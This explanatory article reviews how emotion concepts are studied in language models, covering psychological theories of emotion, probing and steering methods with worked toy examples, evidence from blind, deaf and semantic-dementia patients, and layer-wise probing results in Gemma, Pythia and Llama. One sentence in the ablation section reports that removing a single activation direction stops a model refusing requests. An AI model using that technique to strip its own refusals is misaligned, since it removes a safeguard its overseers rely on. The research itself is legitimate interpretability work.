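# Emotion concepts in language models: what probing finds, and whether text limits them

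## What emotion concepts are and how a model's internal states are read

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Much of that text is about people who are frightened, delighted, bored or desperate, and predicting it well requires some understanding of what such people say and do next. Researchers find patterns in the numbers inside language models that correspond to particular emotions. They can measure how strongly a pattern appears at a given word, compare the patterns with human judgements, and alter a pattern while the model runs to see how its output changes.

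An emotion concept is knowledge of what an emotion is, when it arises and what people who feel it tend to do. Someone who has the concept of fear knows, even when they are not afraid, that footsteps behind a person on an empty street may cause it, that the frightened person will probably walk faster, and that fear is closer to dread than to contentment.

### Knowing what fear is, and being afraid

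Everyday speech uses "fear" for that knowledge, for a state that functions as fear (an animal in it freezes, flees or watches for threats), and for the feeling of being afraid. In people the state and the feeling usually occur together, so one word is adequate for both. But people can easily have the knowledge without the feeling, as when a listener hears that a piece of music is menacing but feels no menace. Warren, Mulholland and Barker (2025), in *Music and art*, distinguish between an emotion that listeners perceive in music and one that the music induces in them, a distinction they take from a review by Spence.

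The distinction between the concept of an emotion and the other parts of emotion matters more for a language model, because a model has no bodily reactions, such as a racing heart, to connect them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) count the concept as one facet of human emotion, alongside its expression in behaviour, its basis in the brain, its bodily correlates and the experience itself. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people and caused by the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. They don't use the term to claim that the model feels anything, and they add that the mechanisms may work quite differently from a human's.

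Emotions and moods share a quality called affect, which has two parts. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, but fear is high in arousal and sadness is low. Philosophers often use "affect" more broadly, for a family of states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* includes emotion, mood, temperament and sensations such as pain in this family. It also distinguishes emotion as a state, such as being angry, from emotion as a process that runs from perceiving something to a bodily response.

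### Four accounts of emotion

Studies of language models borrow their emotion words and their yardsticks from psychology, where there is no agreement on what an emotion is.

In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, the psychologist Paul Ekman (1992) argues that anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise are separate states that evolution shaped to deal with recurring tasks of life. Each is a family of related states. For anger, Ekman and a colleague described more than 60 expressions, all with the brows lowered and drawn together, the upper eyelid raised and the lips tightened. He lists nine characteristics of basic emotions, including a universal signal such as a facial expression, presence in other primates, a distinctive physiology and quick onset. He deliberately left out the feeling itself because researchers knew too little about how subjective experience maps on to the other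 characteristics. Critics often question the choice of emotions. *A Problem for the (Basic) Emotions Construct* notes that theorists' lists differ substantially and argues that surprise fails even a minimal test for being an emotion.

Ekman had given up the idea that one scale from pleasant to unpleasant could capture the differences among emotions. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, thought that two scales could capture most of them. He arranged affect words around a circle, the circumplex, with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical: pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, misery at 180°, depression at 225°, sleepiness at 270° and contentment at 315°. A word's angle determines its mix of valence and arousal. "Excited" was at 48.6°, which on a circle of radius 1 means a valence of cos 48.6° = 0.66 and an arousal of sin 48.6°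 = 0.75.

To test the circle, Russell had 36 students sort 28 emotion words into the eight categories and then place the categories around a circle, with opposite feelings opposite each other. Ten produced exactly the order he had predicted. He designed these tasks so that the students would rely on what they knew about emotion and not on how they felt at the time. He also analysed 343 people's reports of their current states, which supported the same structure. Russell suggested that people use their general knowledge of emotion to describe their own feelings too. If he is right, the circle in self-reports partly reflects people's concepts of emotion, and a similar circle inside a language model is weak evidence that the model feels anything. *Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect* (2026) repeated the sorting using embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words,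 instead of people. It came close to Russell's angles for most of the words, although it placed "tense" on the slightly pleasant side.

Many comparisons between models and people are based on ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. The ratings cover 151 emotion words on three scales: pleasure (that is, valence), arousal, and dominance, the extent to which a person feels in control. Broekens, Hilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models*, reprint some of the values. "Excited" is rated 0.62 for pleasure and 0.75 for arousal, very near its place on the circle. "Loved" and "influential" are both pleasant (0.87 and 0.68) and fairly high in arousal (0.54 and 0.40), but differ widely in dominance (−0.18 and 0.75). Later researchers collected such ratings with drawings instead of labels. *Relations of social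 cognition with affective states* describes a scale that runs from a smiling figure to a frowning one, and reports that raters placed "anger" low on valence, high on arousal and in the middle on dominance.

Two axes are therefore a summary, and some psychologists think two are too few. *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* found that an adequate map of emotion words in three languages needs four dimensions, in order of importance: pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability.

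Appraisal theories start with the judgement that sets off an emotion. Fear differs from sadness, in these theories, because the person evaluates events differently in relation to their goals. Ekman reports a compact version by Stein and Trabasso: in happiness a person attains or keeps a goal, in sadness the person fails to, in anger someone else causes the loss, and in fear the person expects to fail. The version best known among programmers is the model of Ortony, Clore and Collins, which covers reactions to events, to the actions of agents and to objects, and has a logical structure that is well suited to code. Broekens and colleagues wrote the part about events as instructions for ChatGPT, to test whether it could follow them from a described situation to an emotion.

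Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion gives concepts a larger role than any of these. According to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, the theory holds that an emotion arises when the brain uses concepts, learned from experience and from other people, to make sense of sensations from the world and the body. The raw material is core affect, a continuous stream of valence and arousal rooted in bodily signals. *Feeling Like a Woman* gives the example of one person interpreting that stream as excitement while another, with a different history or in a different setting, experiences anxiety. On this view, a model trained only on text might have the concepts but nothing to apply them to. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* criticizes the theory's emphasis on the body as inconsistent with the evidence on an older bodily theory of emotion.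 It instead defines emotions as states that rewards and punishments produce and that give an animal its goals for action.

### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from that list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the result to the list. Engineers call this running list the residual stream, and its values for one token at one layer are an activation. An activation in a large model contains thousands of numbers. The model uses the final layer's activation to compute a probability for every possible next token.

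Training first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In a second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers users. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the resulting model to an author who writes the replies of a character, the Assistant. This distinction complicates any search for emotions in activations, because a pattern for fear might concern the user, somebody in a story or the Assistant.

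### Emotion vectors, with a small example

The most common way to find the pattern for an emotion is to subtract one average of the model's activations from another. For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged across all the stories for that emotion. They then subtracted the mean over all the emotions from each emotion's average. The result is a difference-of-means vector, here called an emotion vector, which is a direction in the space of activations.

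Suppose an activation had just two numbers and there were four emotions. The averages in the table have a grand mean of (2, 1), and subtracting it from each average gives the vectors in the third column. The last column shows scores for a new activation, (2.5, 1.8), calculated as explained below.

| Emotion | Mean activation | Emotion vector | Score of (2.5, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.92 |
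| Calm | (3, 0) | (1, −1) | −0.21 |
| Fear | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0.21 |
| Sadness | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | −0.92 |

The subtraction matters because the stories share a lot that has nothing to do with emotion, such as being English prose about people. Its effect can be measured with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*, or *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|). This is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Before the subtraction, joy and sadness have a cosine similarity of 0.83, as though they were near-synonyms. Afterwards, joy and sadness have a similarity of −1, as do calm and fear, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.

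The first coordinate is positive for joy and calm and negative for fear and sadness, so it can be read as valence. The second separates joy and fear from calm and sadness, and can be read as arousal. Nobody can spot such a pattern by eye among thousands of coordinates, so researchers use principal component analysis. This method finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, then the axis at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The four vectors in the table vary equally in every direction, so the method can't single out an axis. If the first coordinate of each were doubled, the first principal component would be the valence axis, with 80 per cent of the variance. The calculation doesn't label the axis, so calling it "valence" is the researchers' interpretation, which they can check by correlating positions along it with human ratings.

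Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without using axes. The researcher lists how similar each pair of emotions is in one system, does the same for the second, and correlates the two lists. For the toy vectors, the list has six entries, two of −1 and four of 0. The second system could be a group of human raters or a set of brain scans, and it can have any number of dimensions because the method compares only the similarities. Sofroniew and colleagues used the method within one model to test whether 14 of its layers arrange the emotions similarly. A high correlation means that the same pairs of emotions are similar in both systems, though possibly for different reasons.

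### Reading an activation and changing it

To score the new activation, subtract the grand mean, which leaves (0.5, 0.8), and measure how far this reaches along each emotion vector. For joy the sum is (0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) / √2 = 0.92. For fear it is (−0.5 + 0.8) / √2 = 0.21, and calm and sadness get the same two numbers with a minus sign. The token looks joyful, and a little nearer to fear than to calm because its arousal is high. (Dividing by the length of (0.5, 0.8) as well would give cosine similarities, 0.97 in the case of joy.)

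A linear probe is any function that reads a property off an activation with a weighted sum like this one. The weights can come from a difference of means, or a classifier can learn them from labelled examples. If the probe works on examples that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can recover. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe may also track something that merely accompanies the emotion, for example if more of the fear stories take place at night. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that their vectors sometimes responded to features unrelated to emotion, so they computed principal components on emotionally neutral text and removed enough of them from the vectors to account for half the variance in that text. Their main findings held with or without this step. They also came to suspect that another of their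 probes, a classifier trained on dialogues, had mostly learned quirks of its examples.

To find out whether a pattern affects a model's output, researchers have to intervene on it. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. Adding half the fear vector to (2.5, 1.8) gives (2.0, 2.3), which scores 0.92 on fear and still 0.92 on joy, because the two directions are at right angles. If the model now writes more anxious sentences, the change in the activation caused the change in the text. Adding a large enough vector can move activations far outside their normal range. Sofroniew and colleagues state their steering strengths as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at the same layer, so that readers can judge how large the change was.

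Ablation removes a direction or a component, and the researcher looks for what the model can no longer do. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating a single direction was enough to stop a model from refusing requests. In the toy example, removing the joy direction from the new activation, measured from the grand mean, leaves (1.85, 1.15). The scores on joy and sadness are now both 0, because the two emotions lie on one line. An ablation can therefore remove more than its label suggests. It can also appear to remove nothing if the network holds the same information elsewhere.

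Researchers can use a probe to show that a model's internal states contain information about fear, and an intervention to show that altering this information changes what the model writes, but neither method measures whether the model feels anything.

### Text-only, multimodal and embodied systems

A text-only model learns from text and takes in only text. A multimodal model also takes in images, sound or both. In a common design, an extra component converts a picture or a recording into activations, which then pass through the same layers as the words. A multimodal model that takes in images is usually called a vision-language model. It can connect "afraid" with a face as well as with other words, so its concepts have some grounding, meaning a link to perception, action or bodily state.

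An embodied system, in the sense that matters for emotion, has a real or simulated body whose internal variables, such as energy, it must regulate. A robot with motors and a camera does not qualify unless it also has some internal quantity that it can fail to keep within bounds. Broekens and colleagues mention modelling of this kind as one established approach to artificial emotion, alongside appraisal rules. A designer can compute such a system's affect from its needs, so that valence falls as the battery drains and rises as it recharges.

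## What text alone can teach about emotion

A text-only model learns about fear without experiencing a racing heart or seeing a frightened face. Whether this limits its concept of fear depends on where emotion concepts come from, which psychologists were debating long before language models existed.

### The case for the body and the case for language

In 1884 the American psychologist William James argued that fear is a person's awareness of changes in their own body. He thought that the sight of a bear sets off trembling directly and that the fear follows from it, whereas most people suppose that the fear comes first and causes the trembling. Without the bodily changes, he argued, only a cold judgement that the bear is dangerous would remain. The neurologist Antonio Damasio took up the idea in the 1990s. Some of his patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low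 in the middle of the frontal lobes. They reasoned well in tests but made disastrous decisions in their own lives. He proposed that they had lost the bodily signals that mark an option as good or bad before a person has thought it through.

James and Damasio were writing about having an emotion. Their arguments give reason to doubt that a system without a body could feel emotion, and perhaps that emotion could have its usual effects there. But James's observer, who has no bodily reactions, still knows that the bear is dangerous. Grounded cognition, a theory that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou did much to develop, is about concepts themselves. According to this theory, thinking about fear partly re-runs the perceptions, movements and inner states from which the person learned what fear is, so a system with nothing to re-run would have a poorer concept of fear, or perhaps none.

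The case for language starts with the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who observed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. "Frightened" and "scared" both appear near darkness, footsteps and running away, so a program that tracks contexts can learn that the two words are close in meaning. This approach, called distributional semantics, doesn't require the program to have a body. The text it learns from also includes people's descriptions of bodily reactions, such as dry mouths and shaking hands, along with descriptions of what frightened them.

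Barrett's theory of constructed emotion gives some support to each side, since it holds that emotions require both core affect from the body and concepts that people learn partly through language. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* uses the theory to predict that people who lose conceptual knowledge should have trouble constructing emotions, even if their bodies still produce core affect.

### Three claims about the medium

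"The medium constrains emotion representations" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others.

Text may lack some information about emotion. Writers rarely record how a voice shook or exactly how far an eyebrow rose. If such details are part of people's emotion concepts, no method of reading a text-only model will recover them. To refute the claim that text lacks information about a particular property, such as arousal, a researcher needs only to predict human ratings of that property from the model's activations, for words not used to fit the predictor.

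Text may also contain the information but lead a system to organise it differently. Two systems could both distinguish fear from anger, but one might place them close together because both are unpleasant, highly aroused states, while the other places them far apart because frightened and angry people act so differently. Representational similarity analysis and principal components are suited to studying this difference because both describe how emotions are arranged relative to one another.

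Finally, a representation of emotion learned from text may play a different role in a language model than emotion does in an animal. Fear changes an animal's heart rate, what it attends to and where it runs. Even if a language model's representation had the same structure, it might affect only the choice of the next word. To find out, researchers have to alter the representation and watch what changes, or build systems whose affect depends on the needs of a simulated body, because comparing structures doesn't show what a representation does.

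### People blind or deaf from birth

Studies of people born blind or deaf can test whether emotion concepts need a particular sense. Lettieri and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting abstract, modality-specific and experience-dependent coding of affect in the human brain*, recorded the brain activity of 50 people during a full-length film. According to Neuroscience News' *Decoding Emotions*, the film was *101 Dalmatians*, and the blind participants heard its soundtrack while the deaf participants watched a silent version. *A modality-independent proto-organization of human multisensory areas*, a companion study with groups of matching size, lists 11 blind people, 9 deaf people and three groups of ten who could see and hear. One of these three groups had only the sound, one had only the pictures, and one had both.

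Groups of 20 to 22 raters also followed one of the film's three versions. Some marked the emotions they felt from moment to moment, and others rated how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was. For each small volume of brain tissue, Lettieri and colleagues tested how well the raters' emotions predicted changes in activity, and compared the result with predictions from ratings shuffled in time.

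The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region damaged in Damasio's patients, represented categories of emotion independently of the version of the film and of whether the person had ever seen or heard. A region further back, the posterior superior temporal cortex, did the same for valence. Elsewhere in the network, a lifetime without sight or hearing made more difference than the version of the film. The study is therefore evidence against one strong form of the missing-information claim, that a person needs sight, or needs hearing, to have an abstract code for emotion. It is also some evidence that the senses affect how the brain organises emotional information outside these two regions.

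A release from the researchers' institute, published by Medical Xpress (2024), concludes that the brain is wired to generate emotional meaning with or without sight and hearing. "Wired" goes further than the data, because the blind participants in the companion study were 46 on average and the deaf ones 24, so both groups had had decades to learn about emotion from other people. William Haseltine's *Are You Blind and Deaf to Your Feelings?* describes a result suggesting that the emotion code in the prefrontal cortex may depend partly on the meanings of words. If so, the part of the brain least affected by a missing sense also has the most in common with a text-trained model.

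Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, found more direct evidence that words and faces share a map. Their participants followed gradual changes in valence and arousal, shown either by morphing one facial expression into another or by a sequence of phrases. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with the direction of travel through this space, in a pattern that repeated every 60 degrees. Cells that track an animal's position in a room show the same pattern. The map generalised across faces and phrases. However, these participants had learned about emotion through all their senses, so the result shows that phrases can engage the map in an adult brain, but not whether people could form it from phrases alone.

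Caution is also needed because the groups were small and the ratings that Lettieri and colleagues used came from a group of raters, not from the person in the scanner. A code that looks independent of the senses may also depend on the task. *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* notes that some earlier evidence for such codes came from tasks in which people had to recognise the emotion explicitly. Its own participants did a different task and showed representations specific to each sense.

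In *Early visual experience and the recognition of basic facial expressions*, people who had been blind from early in life felt masks of faces and identified the expressions at well above chance. Their pattern of answers was much like that of sighted people, although they received no feedback during the experiment. People can evidently perceive the shape of a smile by touch, which a language model cannot do. *Visual experience shapes bodily representation of emotion* asked 20 early-blind, 20 late-blind and 20 sighted people to indicate where in the body they perceive changes when they have an emotion. Their answers depended on visual experience. One possible reason is that sighted people have spent years watching how emotion shows in other people's bodies.

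A blind person still has hearing, touch and a body with needs, whereas a text-only model has none of these. Studies of blind or deaf people therefore cannot answer James's or Barsalou's arguments.

### Losing concepts and keeping valence

Semantic dementia comes closer to the opposite case. The disease gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean, but in its early stages it leaves vision and reasoning largely intact. In *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014) studied three patients (EG, FZ and CP) and 44 healthy people of similar age. They asked each person to sort photographs of actors scowling, pouting, wrinkling their noses, opening their eyes wide, smiling or looking neutral into whatever groups seemed meaningful, so nobody needed to use an emotion word.

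| Person or group | Piles made | Negative faces put with a different negative expression (share of all faces) |
|---|---|---|
| EG | 3 | 47% |
| FZ | 4 | 44% |
| CP | 4 | 36% |
| 44 healthy people | 7.8 on average | 22% on average |

Putting every negative face into one pile, with no other mistakes, would give a score of 50 per cent in the last column, so EG and FZ came close to treating all unpleasant expressions as the same. EG made three piles, which he called "happy", "nothing" and "rough", while every healthy person made more than three. CP called two of her piles "not up" and "really not up at all". But the patients almost never mixed smiling faces with unpleasant ones.

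Lindquist and colleagues then tried to rule out simpler explanations. They started six piles, each with a photograph of the same woman making a different expression, and asked the patients to continue them. EG did this perfectly and the other two did better than before, so the patients could see that a scowl differs from a pout. Telling FZ and CP what each pile should contain ("angry", "sad" and so on) did not help them sort by emotion. The researchers conclude that people can perceive valence without emotion concepts but need the concepts to see anger or fear.

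Experiments on healthy adults give similar evidence. If a person repeats the word "anger" aloud 30 times, its meaning temporarily fades, an effect called semantic satiation. Lindquist and colleagues found in 2006 that after this repetition, people were slower and less accurate at judging whether two scowling faces matched. Souter, Lindquist and Jefferies (2021) take such results as a sign that language is involved in perceiving emotion even when the task doesn't strictly need it.

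Three patients is a very small sample, and the evidence from CP is weaker than it looks in the table. Her error rate differed from the healthy group's only at p = 0.058 on a one-tailed test, and she had split a single negative pile in two after the researchers told her she could check her work. Smiles were the only pleasant expression in the set, so the task couldn't test whether the patients would confuse pleasant emotions such as pride and amusement.

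Studies of larger groups make the link with lost concepts less certain. In *Discrete Neural Correlates for the Recognition of Negative Emotions*, people with semantic dementia scored 60 for anger and 52 for disgust on a standard test of facial expressions, against 83 and 86 for healthy people, while every group scored above 90 for happiness. That fits Lindquist's account, but patients with two related diseases, one mainly affecting behaviour and the other speech production, did about as badly. Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, also found similar impairments in semantic dementia, behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease, and attribute them to different underlying deficits. A poor score on such a test therefore does not by itself show that someone has lost the concept of anger.

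The location of the damage matters too. Lindquist's patients had lost tissue mainly on the left side of the brain. *A tale of two hemispheres* compared 12 such patients with 10 whose damage was mainly on the right, and the second group had more difficulty recognising anger and happiness. Their difficulty with anger remained after the researchers controlled for differences in semantic knowledge and face processing, so something other than word meaning must contribute to recognising anger. It is also uncertain whether valence survives the loss of concepts as well as Lindquist's three cases suggest. *When affect overlaps with concept* describes the dependence of valence on semantic knowledge as an open question.

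If Lindquist and colleagues are right, a text-trained model might have roughly the conceptual knowledge these patients lost, but lack what they kept. The comparison is flawed because semantic dementia destroys conceptual knowledge whether a person acquired it from words, faces or their own reactions. The patients show that perceiving anger takes conceptual knowledge, but not how much of that knowledge words alone would have supplied. That evidence has to come from systems trained only on text.

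### From ratings of words to statistics of words

By 1957, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues were measuring the emotional side of word meaning with the semantic differential, in which people rate a word on scales between opposites, such as good and bad or fast and slow. A few dimensions account for much of the variation in the ratings. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, identifies two of the leading ones, evaluation and activity, with valence and arousal. Another dimension, potency, contrasts strong with weak and resembles the dominance scale that Russell and Mehrabian used later. Osgood's raters had bodies, so his results show that affect is central to what words mean to people, but not whether a reader without a body could pick it up from the words.

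Word vectors allow a better test. A program builds them from a large body of text by giving each word one list of numbers, which it adjusts until words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. Hollis and Westbury analysed such vectors in 2016 and, according to Hollowell's summary, found valence but not arousal among the leading principal components. A year later, Hollis, Westbury and Lefsrud showed that they could estimate people's affect ratings from word vectors by fitting an equation to a sample of the ratings.

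Principal component analysis uses no human ratings and ranks patterns by how much variation they account for. An equation fitted to human ratings can pick out a pattern that accounts for very little of the variation, provided the pattern is there. So when arousal doesn't appear as a leading component, that is evidence that it is less prominent in word statistics than it is for people, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

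Also in 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) of product reviews. The training included no labels marking which reviews were favourable, but one of the network's units came to track whether the text was positive or negative. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit's value. This "sentiment neuron" was an early demonstration that predicting text can produce an internal signal for valence, and that the signal can affect what a network writes. The demonstration covered only valence, and only in reviews, which people write mainly to praise or complain.

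### Emotion in the token embeddings of Gemma

A transformer also starts with a fixed list of numbers for each token, called a static embedding. The embedding of "racing" is the same whether the next word is "heart" or "car", and only the layers that follow can take context into account. Researchers can therefore compare the embeddings with a deeper layer to estimate how much of an emotion's representation comes from vocabulary and how much the network works out from context.

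Hollowell made this comparison in Gemma 2 27B, a base model from Google, as an addition to a wider replication of Sofroniew and colleagues' work. It used 205,200 new stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the same design. For the baseline, Hollowell replaced every token with its static embedding and built emotion vectors by the same averaging and subtraction. An average of static embeddings ignores word order, so "the dog frightened the boy" and "the boy frightened the dog" have the same average.

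The stories were supposed to convey the emotion without naming it, and Hollowell checked 300 of them and found none that used its own emotion word. The vector for "afraid" therefore comes from the other words in stories about being afraid. Even so, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 in the embeddings, before any layer had run, compared with 0.99 at layer 31 of 46. Across all 171 emotions, the pattern of similarities in the embeddings was close to the pattern at layer 31 (0.88, where 1 would mean identical).

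For the 45 words that also appear in Russell and Mehrabian's list, Hollowell correlated the vectors' first principal component with human ratings of valence and the second with human ratings of arousal. Hollowell produced the "cleaned" vectors in the table by applying the same correction for neutral text as Sofroniew and colleagues.

| Correlation with human ratings | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
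|---|---|---|
| Valence, cleaned vectors | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Valence, raw vectors | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Arousal, cleaned vectors | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Arousal, raw vectors | 0.28 | 0.62 |

In the cleaned vectors, the component accounts for 23 per cent of the variation in human ratings of valence in the embeddings and 52 per cent at layer 31 (these shares are squared correlations). For arousal, the share rises from 3 per cent to 45 per cent. Hollowell infers that the network has to build its own representation of arousal. This makes sense, because pleasant stories contain many pleasant words, which a plain average of the embeddings can detect, while whether somebody is agitated or calm often depends on how words combine. For example, "shook" suggests agitation in "her hand shook with rage" but not in "she shook his hand".

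The inference is plausible but uncertain. With 45 words, the usual 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.12 to 0.45. Hollowell's interval for arousal at layer 31 runs from 0.48 to 0.80, so the rise is probably real. The evidence for a contrast with valence is weaker. In the raw vectors, the correlation rises by nearly the same amount for valence (0.30) as for arousal (0.34). Most of the contrast appears only after cleaning, which raises the correlation for valence in the embeddings and lowers the one for arousal.

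The baseline tests only whether arousal is the second component of the embeddings. Arousal may still be present there in a less prominent form, a distinction the earlier word-vector studies brought out. When Hollowell fitted an equation to several components at layer 31, its correlation with human arousal ratings reached 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the second component alone. The same fit on the embeddings, tested on words left out of the fitting, would help to show whether the layers create the information about arousal or mainly give more weight to information already in the embeddings. Either way, a model that learned only from text ends up with a component that tracks human arousal ratings fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that text lacks the information.

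Training adjusted Gemma's embeddings and layers together, so the embeddings are not independent of the layers either. A model with a different vocabulary or design might store more information about arousal in its embeddings. Hollowell did not test this, but proposes repeating the baseline with the embeddings of Kimi, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot and splits text into different tokens. Claude wrote all the stories, so some of the valence in the baseline may also reflect its tendency to use pleasant words in pleasant stories.

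## Where in the network emotion information sits

In Gemma's embeddings, "afraid" is next to "scared" before any layer has run, but a component that tracks human arousal ratings well appears only deeper in the network. Researchers have looked for the layers that hold emotion information by fitting probes at every depth. They have also switched off, replaced or amplified parts of a layer to see which affect the model's output. Most of this research uses small models with published weights, because outsiders can't read or alter the activations of commercial ones.

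### Sentiment as a direction, and where the model stores it

The sentiment neuron of 2017 was one unit in a recurrent network. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for an equivalent in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small transformers. They filled a film review template with either positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated") and recorded the activation at the adjective. They then used five methods, including a difference of means, a trained classifier and principal component analysis, to find the direction that separates positive from negative. In GPT-2's first layer, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.03 between any of them and a random direction.

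A word's reading along this direction depends on its context as well as on the word itself. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the reading at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the method. The representation of "doubt" shifts from the word's usual tone in early layers to its tone in that sentence in later layers.

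Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction by activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two texts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. In the directional version, the researcher swaps only the activation's component along one direction. On real film reviews, a swap at a single layer of Pythia-1.4b reversed the model's verdict 53.5 per cent of the time, using a direction optimised to change verdicts on the template reviews. With the four simpler methods, the verdict reversed 12 to 17 per cent of the time. Swaps carried over best from template reviews to real ones near the middle of the network.

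A model has a separate activation for every token at each layer, so emotion information has a position in the text as well as a depth in the network. Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment information accumulates in Pythia at tokens with no emotional meaning of their own, such as commas, full stops and names. In one test, the model read that John hates parties and Mark loves them, and then had to continue "John feels very". Swapping the information at the words before the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for swapping it at the commas alone. In a related test, the full stop after each phrase had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase. This rose to 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens followed the phrases.

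The same thing happens in natural text. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction at every token, which cut accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent (guessing would give 50). Removing it only at commas cut accuracy to 82 per cent, nearly half as large a drop. The commas' share is only about a quarter when the effect is measured by the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. That gap fell by 71 per cent when the direction was removed at every token and by 18 per cent when it was removed only at commas.

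Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction might be a summary of several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility by keeping the event in a text fixed while varying the sentiment and how the writer uses it.

### Which layer is best

Sentiment covers only valence, so later studies added named emotions. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) fitted twelve kinds of classifier to the layers of three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used three collections of film reviews and one of short messages labelled joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise. The sentiment of a review was easiest to detect in the middle layers, but the six emotions were easier to detect in early ones. Sentiment probes also outperformed the models' own answers to prompts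 by up to 14 per cent, so the activations contained information that the models did not fully use in their replies.

Zhang and Zhong assembled 400,000 utterances, balanced across emotions, for *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025). They found that emotion-related structure appears in early layers and peaks before the final one. Hollowell, Maheswaran and Desarkar's *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (2026) instead identifies a representation in later layers that is consistent across datasets.

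Two more studies report exact layers. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a separate classifier for every pair of emotions, using Reddit comments. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used people's descriptions of events that had made them feel a particular emotion.

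| Study | Model | What the probe distinguishes | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Palma and colleagues | Llama 1B, 3B and 8B | Positive and negative film reviews | Middle layers, about 90% accuracy |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Llama 1B, 3B and 8B | Six emotions in short messages | Early layers |
| Choi and Weber | Gemma-2-9B | Pairs from 20 emotion categories | Layer 20 of 42, but above 90% on average at every layer |
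| Choi and Weber | Mistral-7B | Pairs from 16 emotion categories | Layer 27 of 32; the average ranges from about 55% to 89% across layers |
| Tak and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 categories, including neutral | Layer 10 of 16, with little gain afterwards |

These answers conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers probed different tokens. An average over a whole text includes the emotional words themselves, whose tone a probe can detect from the first layers. The last token of a prompt holds no information about the emotion until the network has carried it there over several layers. Di Palma and colleagues compared six ways of combining tokens and found that the last token was not consistently the best. They point out that "I'm happy because my name is XYZ" expresses its sentiment at the start.

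The texts also differ. People writing short messages often name what they feel, so a probe may identify the emotion from little more than individual words. A film review can praise the actors and condemn the film, so the network has to combine the parts before a probe can detect the overall opinion. This may be why the six emotions were detectable in earlier layers than positive and negative sentiment in the Llama models. But Di Palma and colleagues' comparison changes both the texts and the labels, so the labels could also explain the difference.

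A linear probe also misses information that a weighted sum can't extract. When Tak and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy in the early layers rose considerably, though both kinds of probe peaked around layer 10. The peak therefore shows where information about emotion is easiest to read, but some of it is present earlier.

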